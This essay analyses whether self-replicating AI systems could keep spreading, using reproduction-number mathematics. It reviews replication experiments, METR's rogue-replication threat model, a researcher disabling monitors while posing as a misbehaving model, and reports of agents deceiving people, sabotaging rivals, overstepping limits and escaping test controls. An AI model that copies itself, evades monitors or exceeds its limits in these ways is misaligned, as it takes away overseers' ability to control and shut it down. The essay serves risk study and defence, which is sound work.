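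爱范儿 reports that 92% of infections on home networks were gone within 14 days when internet providers restricted infected customers' connections and told them to clean their devices. Without notification, 74% were gone in that time. If infections were removed at a constant rate, they would last about 5.5 days on average with notification and 10.4 days without it.

With an average life of 5.5 days, the population would grow in the first three rows if every set-up succeeded, but only in the first row at 45% success. At 10.4 days, it would grow in every case except the slowest model at 45% success. Ordinary clean-up could therefore stop a slow replicator, but only narrowly. These figures may also make defenders look more effective than they are, because a provider can restrict a customer only after it has noticed the infection.

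### A copy that occupies fifteen boxes

Each copy of the Gemma model is spread across a group of 15 boxes, each holding a different part, so the copy stops working when the group loses one box, unless it can replace the missing part. The table's assumption that each copy is removed all at once is therefore wrong for this model. If a box stays infected for 10.4 days on average, a group of 15 loses one about every 17 hours, and the chance that all 15 last through a 71-hour set-up is about 1%.

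In a population of 133,000 groups, unplugging any one box would make no difference to the network, as 量子位 writes, but it would affect the group that lost the box. A successful replicator would have to keep repairing itself while copying itself, and the researchers' experiment with real boxes didn't test this.

Growth also requires more devices, because each new copy of the Gemma model needs another 15 boxes. If every box needed a full set-up of 71 to 150 hours, a parent would take about six to thirteen weeks to make one copy. It would probably be much faster, because a method that works on one box should work on others of the same kind. Still, the time per copy depends heavily on whether the published estimate is for one device or for a whole group.

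Qwen3.5-9B would have a milder version of the same problem. At half a byte per parameter, it needs about 4.5 GB, slightly more than one box has. Stronger compression might make it fit, but would make it somewhat less capable.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. They think small replicators may be possible soon after. The forecast uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The trend they fitted for open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters rises by about 13.7 points a year, and they extended it until it reached GLM-5.2's score.

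At that rate, small models gain a little over one point a month. The study came out in mid-October, so the trend line must have been only about three points below GLM-5.2 then. Because the gap is so small, the forecast date is quite uncertain. An error of three points in either score would move it by about three months.

The trend fits the past data closely, with an R² of 0.95 (a statistical measure of fit, unrelated to the reproduction number), which is a good reason to expect the scores of small models to keep rising for a few more months. Inferring the ability to replicate from those scores is less certain because, as 0xAI机器学习 points out, the index measures general ability, not success in real attacks.

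Two models with the same score can have different strengths. A small model might match GLM-5.2 on questions with short answers and still lose track of an installation that takes 100,000 tokens. The small models in the study failed mainly at joining the steps together, so an average over many benchmarks could easily overstate their abilities.

The ability might also arrive earlier than forecast, because the minimum score needed may be lower than that of GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed the process. The threshold could be anywhere between that score and the score of the best model that failed. As in the Fudan trials, a model with a low success rate could easily have failed every time by chance.

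The narrow form of the forecast is easy to check by running the best model under 30 billion parameters through the same eight-device test. But passing would only show that the model matches GLM-5.2 under the same easy conditions, and the model would still have to run on the devices at a usable speed.

### The critics

Kurtzer objected that the researchers' software launched the programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target devices required no login. He wrote that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate the headline's claim. The Dispute Index reports similar criticism from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site.

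Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the lack of a login is a limitation, and they call the network result an upper bound on real-world success. Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the simplified tests left out some security steps. The test doesn't measure how often GLM-5.2 would gain control of a protected device, but it does provide some evidence about installing a model afterwards, which was the hardest stage for the Palisade agents.

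The result is an upper bound only for GLM-5.2 with the same tools and instructions. Later systems with a better model or a better scaffold could do more.

The objection about instructions is weaker, because the study is about capability, not about whether models would spread on their own initiative.

The Dispute Index also objects that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and this objection is the most damaging to the claim of self-replication. When a large model on a server installs a small model on other machines, the process is closer to automated software installation than to self-replication. The test also needed the server and eight cloud machines, so it took place in the kind of facility that, according to the study's title, a replicator may not need.

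Zhou and Freeman's warning depends on combining results from different models. Gemma ran on the cheap devices, Qwen handled varied hardware and GLM-5.2 completed the process, but no model did all three. The critics are right that nobody has demonstrated the combination, but they haven't shown that it is far off. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

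*Anthropic warns small AI models could self-replicate through IoT devices* (2026) describes the finding as "necessarily tempered" by the difficulties in the experiment. Some of these, such as small models losing track of a long task, should shrink as models improve. Others are limits of the hardware, since a better model of the same size would still need 13 GB of memory and produce a token only every few seconds on these devices, although it might need far fewer tokens to finish the job.

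## What the cases have in common, and the evidence that would settle the question

The table compares the main cases. Generations are copying steps from the first system.

| Case | What the system copied | Self-sufficient copies? | Who started the copy | Generations observed | Source of targets | Removal | Can we estimate R? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worms of 2001 to 2008 | A small program | Yes | Its parent | Many, uncounted | Each copy searched the internet | By owners, mostly late | Above one at first, size uncertain |
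| Fudan chain | Weights and scaffold | Yes, on the parent's computer | Its parent | 2 | Same computer | None | No, number of trials missing |
| Palisade, saved copies | Weights and scaffold | Yes | Usually the researchers' software | 3, in separate steps | One named target per run | None | No, only success per attempt |
| Palisade, four machines | Weights and scaffold | Yes | Its parent | 3 | One named target per copy | None | No, the chain couldn't branch |
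| Toronto worm | Program and instructions | No, shared model servers | Its parent | Up to 7 | Copies searched a 33-machine network | None | No, only early growth |
| EternalSeedBox | A program without an AI model | Yes, while it could pay rent | Its parent | Several | Imitation marketplace | Leases ran out | Only with income the researchers set |
| Spore.fun | An agent with altered settings | Only while its tokens sold | Its parent, under the project's rules | 4 | Bought computing power | Agents that missed the target had to delete themselves | Yes, roughly |
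| Anthropic network test | A small model, installed by a larger one | No, the larger model ran elsewhere | Disputed | Between 1 and 7 | Eight reachable devices | None reported | No |

No case meets all four conditions: an AI model that copies itself, freedom to branch, targets that the copies find themselves, and somebody removing the copies. There is almost no population data on the cases with a self-copying model, and all the good data comes from the other cases.

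### When one replication implies another

One complete replication is good evidence that a second is possible if the parent gives the copy everything it used, including the instruction to replicate, and starts it on a similar machine. Code Red met these conditions. The agents in Palisade's run across four machines did too, although the researchers supplied each new target.

The inference fails if the copy gets less than the parent had. Claude and GLM-5.2 installed models weaker than themselves, so their success is little evidence of what the installed models could do. The Fudan system passed on an order that extended only to the next copy. Researchers can often spot this kind of failure after a single replication by comparing what the parent had with what the copy got.

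A lack of resources has stopped more growing populations than the failure of any of the other three premises in the induction argument. The worms ran short of uninfected machines or network capacity, EternalSeedBox ran out of money, and Spore.fun's agents lost their buyers. But this may be partly because the other premises were easy to meet in those cases. The experiments in which a model copied its own weights ended too early, or had too few targets, to show what would stop a longer line of copies.

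The three hops that Air and colleagues measured with their largest Qwen model show where single attempts fail. Together they include 255 runs without refusals, of which 25 produced a working copy. Of the 230 failures, 28 came before the agent had full control of the target and 202 came after. In more than half of the failures (126), the first agent had control but never started the second one. This may be due more to the researchers' two-agent scaffold than to the model.

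### A chain, reliable chains and growth

Chains of AI copies have occurred in Palisade's run across four machines and, with a borrowed model, in the Toronto worm. One well-documented example is enough to establish that such a chain has occurred.

Nobody has shown that such chains are reliable. Showing this would require a success rate for whole chains, and neither the Fudan nor the Palisade researchers published how many chains they attempted.

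Whether R would be above one outside the laboratory also depends on how many attempts each copy gets. An unreliable system can have an R above one if each copy finds many targets, but even a reliable system can't if each copy finds only one. Longer chains in the laboratory would therefore be impressive, but they wouldn't bring us much closer to knowing R.

### What a decisive test would measure

A test of recursion needs to follow ordinary copies instead of the best ones. The researchers would start several first-generation systems and let each make as many copies as it could. They would leave every copy as its parent left it, even if it had a bad configuration or no instructions. Only the parent could start a copy, and each copy would have to run its own model. The researchers would follow every copy until it stopped for good and count its successors, recording a zero for each copy that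 had none.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already has a task in RepliBench that tests whether a copy can do what its parent did. A decisive test would repeat that task over several generations, using exact copies.

If the second generation faces different machines from the first, a change in the success rate could come from the machines rather than the copying. Researchers could avoid this by drawing every copy's targets at random from the same large pool. They could also run fresh installations alongside the later generations. If the fresh installations did as well as the first generation, and the copies did worse on the same targets, the copying would be the cause.

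Such a test needs more runs than anyone has published. Suppose the success rate per attempt is 30% in one generation and 20% in the next. With five attempts per copy, that is the difference between an R of 1.5 and an R of exactly one, so it matters a great deal. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The number of runs needed in each generation is about

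n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the power, and the second is the random variation in the two rates. Palisade had at most 114 refusal-free runs per hop. Distinguishing its second-hop rate of 9% from its third-hop rate of 6% would take about 1,200 runs at each hop.

The formula assumes independent runs, so each second-generation run should start from a different copy. If researchers instead made ten runs from each saved copy, and runs from the same copy had results with a correlation of 0.1, they would need 1.9 times as many runs, or about 550.

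Getting 290 different copies at a 30% success rate would take nearly 970 first-generation runs. That is far more first-generation runs than the comparison needs, so the second generation could be smaller. About 580 first-generation runs, plus one run from each of the roughly 175 copies they produce, would be enough to detect the same difference.

Cost isn't much of an obstacle. Air and colleagues estimate that the single GPU their smaller models need rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and a replication took at most about an hour. With one GPU for the parent and one for the target, 755 runs would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000, plus the researchers' time. Following every copy until it stops running would cost more, because some copies would run for days.

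### How to estimate R from a family tree

Epidemiologists estimate R from individual cases by first working out who infected whom, usually by interviewing patients or comparing virus samples. Then they count how many people each patient infected and average the counts for patients who fell ill at about the same time.

When a case has several possible sources, epidemiologists divide the credit according to how well each source fits the usual interval between infections. If an AI copy appeared on day 5, and a parent from day 1 was three times as likely as one from day 4, the older parent would be credited with 0.75 of a successor and the younger one with 0.25. Researchers who build their own test can avoid the problem by labeling each copy with its parent.

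The grouping matters because R changes during an outbreak. Spore.fun had one original agent, then two, six, four and one in the following generations. These 14 agents made 13 successors, an average of 0.93, which is below one as it is in any finished tree. The first three agents made eight successors, an average of 2.7, and the other eleven made five, an average of 0.45. Three agents are far too few for a precise estimate, but the overall average would not show the change at all.

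Stopping an outbreak early causes a different bias, because recent copies haven't had time to make all their successors. Take the earlier example in which each copy makes 0.3 new copies a day and has a 0.1 chance per day of removal, so that R is 3. If researchers start one copy and stop after 20 days, they will on average have seen about 80 new copies and 27 removals, with 55 copies still running. Here is what they would get from three ways of estimating R:

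| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average successors of all copies | 0.99 |
| Average successors of removed copies only | 0.97 |
| New copies divided by removals | 3.0 |

Leaving out the copies that are still running doesn't correct the estimate, because most copies in a growing population are young, and those already removed are mainly ones that ran only briefly. Dividing new copies by removals works because both counts cover the same total running time, which cancels to leave the copying rate divided by the removal rate, b/d.

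The Toronto runs of Guan and colleagues had no removals, so they give no finite ratio. The long EternalSeedBox run of Dogariu and Pouwelse gives 1.4, but this figure averages its early growth with a much longer period of near balance.

Dividing the two counts is only right if the rates stay constant. AI copies may well make no successors on their first day and many on their third. Demographers handle this by working through each age in turn:

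R = the sum, over all ages, of (share of copies still running) × (successors per running copy at that age)

Suppose all copies run through day one without making a successor, 80% run on day two and make an average of 0.8 successors each, and 50% run on day three and make an average of 0.6 each, then all stop. R is 0 + 0.64 + 0.30 = 0.94. Researchers who followed each copy for only two days would get 0.64 and could not work out the missing 0.30 from their data.

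How precisely researchers can estimate R depends on how evenly copies reproduce. They would need complete counts of successors for about 240 copies to tell an R of 1.2 from an R of one, at the same significance and power as before, if those counts varied no more than random chance would produce. They would need roughly 3,000 copies if the counts were as uneven as in the COVID-19 estimate. A few dozen family trees would probably settle whether recursion works, but not whether R is slightly above or below one.

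### What a laboratory leaves out

Even a perfect laboratory test would give R only for the laboratory. Nobody can responsibly run the same test on the open internet, so researchers have to measure the outside conditions separately and combine them. In rough form,

R = machines checked per day × share that are suitable × success rate on a suitable machine × days a copy lasts

A machine is suitable if it can run the model, the copy can reach it, and it has a weakness the copy can exploit. Suppose one machine in 100,000 is suitable, the copy succeeds on 9% of suitable machines, and it lasts ten days. For R to be one, the copy has to find about 11 suitable machines, which means checking 1.1 million machines, or a little over one a second, compared with Code Red's 11 a second. If only one machine in ten million is suitable, it has to check about 130 a second, and such a conspicuous search would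 probably shorten the copy's life.

Both densities are made up, and they differ by a factor of 100. The success rate, which experiments usually measure, can rise at most elevenfold from 9%. Laboratory work seems to have concentrated on the less uncertain part of the formula, at least for machines with GPUs.

Device surveys could narrow the estimate of the density of machines that a copy could take over. Researchers already count the machines that respond on the public internet and identify the software they run. A survey for this purpose would have to estimate how many have enough memory and a suitable processor, and how many of those have a known, unpatched flaw. It would still miss machines on private networks, which a copy already inside the network could reach, and flaws that only a capable agent would find.

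Honeypots are decoy machines that record attacks. Decoys that appeared to have GPUs could show how often attackers try to install a language model on a machine they have broken into, and whether they adapt to what they find there, as an AI agent would. If the number of such attacks doubled regularly, the counts would give a growth rate, as those from CAIDA's monitor did for Conficker. But a honeypot can't measure how many successors a copy produces, because its operators have to block the outgoing attacks that would create them.

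Incident reports could supply the removal rate, if companies recorded when an intruder's program started and when they removed the last of it. Air and colleagues list signs that could reveal a copy, including large file transfers, unusual GPU use and new model servers. Nobody seems to have published how quickly real security teams react to these signs. Reports also cover only intrusions that somebody noticed. If half of all copies went unnoticed for months, the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cite would badly underestimate a copy's average life.

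Researchers could test some of this in the laboratory by mixing secure machines with vulnerable ones, hiring a security team to defend the network, and repeating the test at several densities of vulnerable machines. They could then plot a curve showing where R crosses one, and use surveys to find where the real internet falls on it.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent making a self-sufficient copy of itself outside a test. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still treated this as something Anthropic expects soon. Spore.fun comes closest, since its agents produced successors on a live market, but they did so under rules that people had set for that purpose.

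Several reports from 2026 describe self-replicating text or malware, which could be mistaken for an AI system copying itself. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes hostile instructions that AI agents copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. Only the text spread, and OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Claude agents in controlled tests sabotaged their rivals and escalated to self-replicating malware. Such malware can be dangerous, but it isn't a copy of Claude.

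Other incidents show AI agents acting in the real world without copying themselves. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed, in which Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operations. Air and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed test environment without any transfer of weights.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test in July 2026. The incident isn't a known case of replication, but it bears on whether a laboratory would detect one. The institute's security team discovered it by noticing unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. An agent copying its weights out of a laboratory would cause a much larger transfer, so a watchful laboratory would have a fair chance of noticing. An open-weight model on a rented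 server has no such security team watching it.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that R is below one, because nobody knows how many people have tried. If a hundred independent releases had all died out, we could be fairly confident that the chance of a lasting outbreak was below about 3% per release under those conditions, but with no releases we would have learned nothing. Small outbreaks could also have ended before anyone recognised them, and investigators who found a language model on a hacked server might assume a person had put it there.

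### Is gaining access still the limiting step?

Most of the Palisade failures came after the break-in, but the targets were easy. A much harder test followed in December 2026.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network that had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Success in all 12 puts its true success rate above about 74%, with 95% confidence.

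The conditions still favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026) lists the main caveats in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than the researchers had intended. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to alarms, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. It was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most company networks.

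The models' goal was to gain administrative control over one part of the network. They didn't have to find the network, install a model on it or remain there afterwards. So the test gives strong evidence about the break-in, but no direct evidence about the steps where the Palisade agents mostly failed.

Another outside evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports weaker results. The model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two evaluations may just define "hardened" differently. Irregular also found almost no progress in evading detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Better break-ins raise the success rate, but if evasion has stalled, copies may not survive much longer on average than before.

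Difficult targets also take time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's lasted 42.6 hours and cost $429. A copy that survived for ten days could attack about 15 such networks one after another at the faster speed, or five or six at the slower one. Even the slower speed would allow an R above one if most attempts led to a working copy. But the faster run used 73 million tokens, and a self-sufficient copy would have to process them on hardware it had taken over rather than in OpenAI's data centres.

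Neither OpenAI model can copy itself, because its weights are private. Open-weight models lagged by six to ten months in the cyber tests that AISI ran in 2025, and a later evaluation found smaller gaps. If the 2025 lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular tested in September 2026, open-weight models would catch up with it between about March and July 2027. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in ability.

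Gaining access is therefore probably no longer the main limit for the best closed models when nobody is actively defending the target. For a self-sufficient population, the harder parts now seem to be finding enough suitable machines, getting the model to run on them, and lasting long enough to repeat the process. Access could become the main limit again wherever defenders first use the same models to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

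### Findings that would count against recursion

The clearest negative result would be a success rate that fell with each generation while fresh installations kept succeeding on the same targets. If the rate fell from 30% to 20% to 13% and each copy made five attempts, R would fall from 1.5 to about 0.7 by the third generation. The population would grow briefly and then die out, even with unlimited machines. The evidence would be stronger if capable models also failed to repair the faults they inherited, because repair is the main reason to expect AI agents to do better than a fixed program.

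Evidence that parents rarely start their copies would also count against recursion. The few Palisade runs that tested this had a low success rate. If several hundred runs with a stronger model did no better, starting a copy would look like a real barrier and not just a weakness of one scaffold.

R could be low in the open for reasons unrelated to the copies' abilities. Surveys might find that suitable machines are so rare that a copy would almost always reveal itself before finding one. Defenders in a realistic test might remove copies within an hour or two, before most had made a successor. Either result would leave recursion possible in principle but make sustained growth unlikely.

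Some negative results deserve much less weight. We would expect a single broken chain from a system with a moderate success rate, and a model that refuses in one test may comply in another. Any result for a particular model also goes out of date quickly, as the gains between versions of Claude in the Palisade tests showed. Measurements of machine density and removal times should stay useful for longer, since they depend on how quickly millions of owners replace and patch their machines.

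## What a reproduction number above one would mean for risk

When R is below one, the number of copies depends on how many people keep launching new ones. If people launch 100 copies in every generation and R is 0.9, the number of new copies levels off at about 1,000 per generation, since 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. The population dies out once the launches stop. When R is above one, the copies more than replace themselves, so arresting whoever launched the first one has no effect on growth.

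When R is above one, a clean-up that misses some copies may only delay the outbreak. In the earlier example with an R of 3 and a doubling time of 3.5 days, suppose defenders remove 99% of the copies in one sweep and change nothing else. The remaining copies need 6.6 doublings to multiply by 100, so the population is back to its old size in about 23 days. If a sweep misses only one copy, the outbreak still has a one in three chance of dying out, but if it misses four, the chance is about 1%.

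Air and colleagues write that nobody can contain such an agent at a single point and that every copy must be disabled. That is true as long as R stays above one. If defenders push R below one and keep it there, the copies they miss will die out, though this may take a long time. With an R of 0.8, a population of 10,000 copies needs about 41 generations to shrink to one and makes about 40,000 further copies on the way. With an R of 0.5, it needs about 13 generations and makes about 10,000 further copies.

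### What the threshold leaves open

R above one doesn't determine how large an outbreak gets. Suppose that copies choose their targets at random and that owners fix every machine they clean. The standard epidemic model then gives the share z of suitable machines that host a copy at some point:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

In the equation z = 1 − e^(−Rz), z is the share of suitable machines infected by the end of the outbreak, and e^(−Rz) is the chance that a machine is never infected. The share is 18% for an R of 1.1, 58% for 1.5, 80% for 2 and 94% for 3, so a system just above the threshold would miss most of its possible targets. The number of suitable machines can matter more than R, because 94% of 1,000 machines is 940, while 18% of 100,000 is 18,000.

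How fast the population grows depends on the generation time. At an R of 2, it needs about ten generations to grow from one copy to a thousand. That leaves defenders more than three months if each generation takes ten days, but only ten hours if each takes an hour.

The reproduction number does not measure how much harm each copy does. According to a 2025 study cited by Live Science, an agent's objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy. Spreading can also conflict with doing harm, since a copy that uses all its computing power to make successors has none left for anything else.

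Finally, R can fall during an outbreak, so for risk it matters most whether it stays above one after defenders respond.

### METR's account of rogue replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes how a lasting population might come about. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Capable agents get out of their developers' control, for example because someone steals or publishes the weights, and some begin to operate without human direction.
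2. The agents make money and use it to obtain computing power for more copies.
3. They spread the copies over many hidden locations, so that the authorities can't easily shut them down.
4. The population becomes large enough to do serious damage.

For the second step, METR considered a common fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier by email and trick a company into sending them money. If rogue agents captured 5% of this market, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $2 an hour per GPU, $200 million would rent about 11,000 GPUs for a year, enough to run more than 5,000 copies of the largest Qwen model in the Palisade experiments. But the 5% is an assumption, and agents have so far mostly lost money when they tried to run lawful businesses.

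METR thought shutdown would be hard because agents could get around basic identity checks with shell companies, or buy gaming GPUs from ordinary shops. After speaking to experts, it concluded that agents that used known anonymity methods competently could probably hide most of their clusters. It found no decisive barrier to a large rogue population.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that once a population has spread across many organisations, no single party has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere. A company may believe it has retired its agents while copies are still running, and others could still hold it responsible for what those copies do.

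METR nevertheless gave low priority to testing for a specific replication threshold. A good argument for this is that the first step in replication usually requires weights that outsiders can get. Criminals can then use the same model, probably with more money and better access to hardware than agents acting alone. A model that could sustain a hidden population would also be dangerous in other ways, such as cyberattacks, and companies already test for those. The argument is weaker if R is well above one, because a self-sustaining population would continue without a criminal gang that the police could arrest.

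### Small rogue deployments inside AI companies

METR has since examined an earlier stage of the problem. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored those models.

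METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small deployment. But according to its *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This finding about rogue deployments is relevant because a private model can copy itself outside its company only if its weights get out first, and agents that work inside the company are among the few that could take them. While those agents remain inside, they run on computers the company can switch off. The finding gives no estimate of R, because a rogue deployment doesn't have to reproduce.

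The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents were also noticeably weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering.

To test the safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, posing as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. This is somewhat reassuring, because the most advanced models did need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

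The assessment was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. The companies could also redact private information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. METR stands by its conclusions, but they describe the models of February and March 2026. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

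OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, later in 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in internal cyber evaluations got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The incident makes the first step of METR's account look more realistic, though it isn't a known case of replication.

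### Serious harm with R below one

An AI system can do a great deal of damage even if its reproduction number, R, stays below one. Each launch produces 1/(1 − R) copies on average, counting the first, and people can launch the system as often as they like. A criminal group could use it even if the copies don't sustain themselves, just as it can use phishing emails that don't forward themselves.

A system that makes fewer copies can also do more damage if each copy is more harmful. Suppose someone launches 1,000 copies of a system with an R of 0.8, and each copy does $100,000 of damage by stealing data or locking files. There would be about 5,000 copies in total, doing $500 million of damage. A system with an R above one that reached 50,000 home devices and did $50 of damage on each would do $2.5 million of damage. Ranking these hypothetical systems by R alone would put the second above the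 first, even though it does far less damage.

Repeated launches also let people improve the system. Someone who sees one version die out can correct its most common failure and try again, so a later version may keep copying itself even if the earlier ones all died out.

Outside experts told Live Science something similar about the Palisade study. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought the realistic near-term worry was criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. He considered self-replication less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords.

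### Growth that stays a nuisance

A system with a reproduction number above one may also do little harm. If it can only break into neglected devices with old, known flaws, it can spread quickly without ever reaching a hospital or a bank. Conficker was still on nearly a million machines six years after it appeared, and most people had stopped noticing it. A slow model running on a TV box might only use electricity and the owner's internet connection.

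This holds only while the model cannot break into better-protected devices. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. Its weights are private and it is far too large to run on a TV box, but if copies of a comparable open-weight model reached GPU machines, they would not be confined to neglected devices.

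A harmless population can also become harmful later. A copy that can download weights from a public website, as some agents did in the Palisade runs, could replace its model whenever somebody releases a better one that its machine can run. The harm per copy could then rise without any new break-ins, because each copy would already have access to its machine.

### How much of the spread defenders must block

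Suppose defenders prevent a share s of the successors that copies would otherwise have made. The new reproduction number is R × (1 − s), and it is below one when

s > 1 − 1/R

If R is 3, meaning each copy makes three more on average, defenders have to block more than two thirds of new copies to bring R below one. The general threshold is 1 − 1/R, the same formula epidemiologists use to work out what share of people need to be immune to stop a disease.

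| R before any new measures | Share of spread to block |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 44 | 98% |

The last row gives the R that Code Red would have had if owners had restarted their machines once a day. A modest countermeasure is enough to stop the spread when R is just above one, but even a very good one fails when R is high.

Patching reduces the number of targets. If copies choose targets at random, patching two thirds of the suitable machines reduces R by two thirds. After Code Red's second outbreak, owners had patched 64% of the machines it had previously infected. Patching at that rate would reduce an R of 3 to 1.08, not quite enough to bring it below one.

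Removing infected devices shortens the life of a copy. If copies make successors at a steady rate and last ten days on average, defenders have to cut that average to 3.3 days to bring an R of 3 down to one. But if copies make most of their successors on the first day, removing the original copies on the third day lowers R very little.

Checks by companies that rent out computing power affect only the copies that rent it. If 40% of successors start on rented machines and the rest on hijacked ones, perfect checks would reduce an R of 3 to 1.8. Such checks would stop a population that had to pay for everything, such as the one METR described, unless the copies rented through shell companies or bought GPUs from shops.

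Several partial measures can together bring R below one, because the effects of independent measures multiply. If three such measures each block 30% of the spread, 0.7³, or 34%, of it remains, which reduces an R of 3 to 1.03, just above one. If each blocks 40%, R falls to 0.65.

In practice the measures probably aren't independent, because an organisation that patches quickly also tends to notice intruders. Suppose half of all suitable machines belong to owners who do everything right and the other half to owners who do nothing. Copies that choose targets at random then have an R of 1.5 among the neglected machines, and further spending on the well-run half would not change this. The outbreak would grow, but only among the neglected machines.

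OpenAI argues that there is now a "defender's window", in which AI can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. It wants governments to require AI developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control. Such broad duties would lower R mainly by reaching the neglected machines. Protecting a company's own weights from theft is also worthwhile, but it reduces the number of outbreaks that start rather than the R of one that has started.

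### Copies that adapt

All these calculations assume that defensive measures keep working. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that replication combined with adaptation favours copies that are better at avoiding detection, earning money or resisting interference. Defensive measures strengthen this selection by removing the copies that can't cope with them.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies with an R of 3, and defenders introduce a measure that blocks 70% of the spread of 990 of them, reducing their R to 0.9. The other ten use a slightly different method, and the measure blocks only 20% of their spread, so their R is 2.4. The total falls to about 860 in the second generation and stays there in the third. By the fifth it is about 1,380, and more than half are of the resistant kind. Defenders who judged the measure by the first two generations would think it was working.

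Real AI copies might not need a chance variation to adapt. An agent that notices a blocked route could look for another and record it in the notes it passes to its copies, so adaptation could take hours instead of generations. Defenders would then need a supply of new measures, or measures that are hard to get round. A copy could adapt to a filter that recognises one version of its code much more easily than to a lack of machines that can run its model.

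Adapting to a defence can also slow a copy's reproduction. A copy that searches slowly to avoid attention finds fewer targets, and one that pays for anonymity has less money for successors. If hiding doubles a copy's lifetime but cuts its rate of reproduction to a third, R falls by a third. So selection doesn't automatically undo a defence, even when some copies escape it.

Even when an AI system can replicate reliably, shutting down a server removes the copies on it and the successors they would have made. Whether this is enough to stop the spread depends on R. *The AI Risk Spectrum* therefore overstates the case when it argues that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once a system can replicate reliably.

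### Could anyone shut it down?

The public argument over the danger mostly followed the Palisade study of May 2026. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned in The Guardian that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers around the world. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports this warning and the objections of Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity.

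O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected the outcome to look much less frightening in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring". He also asked how much noise it would make to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in. But he valued the research and thought it was probably the first time an AI model had exploited flaws to copy itself onto a new server.

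O'Reilly and Ladish disagree less than the headlines suggested. O'Reilly was talking about today's models on monitored networks, where copies would be easy to detect, so fewer attempts would succeed and each copy would last less time. Ladish was making a forecast, and in his scenario copies wouldn't need to survive on monitored networks as long as there were enough unmonitored machines with suitable hardware, but nobody has published a good count of those machines.

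The traffic argument is strong when a copy sends its weights from machine to machine inside one company. It is weaker when the copy downloads them from a public website, or sends only its program and relies on a model running elsewhere. But in those cases defenders can watch or shut down the website or the model that the copies depend on.

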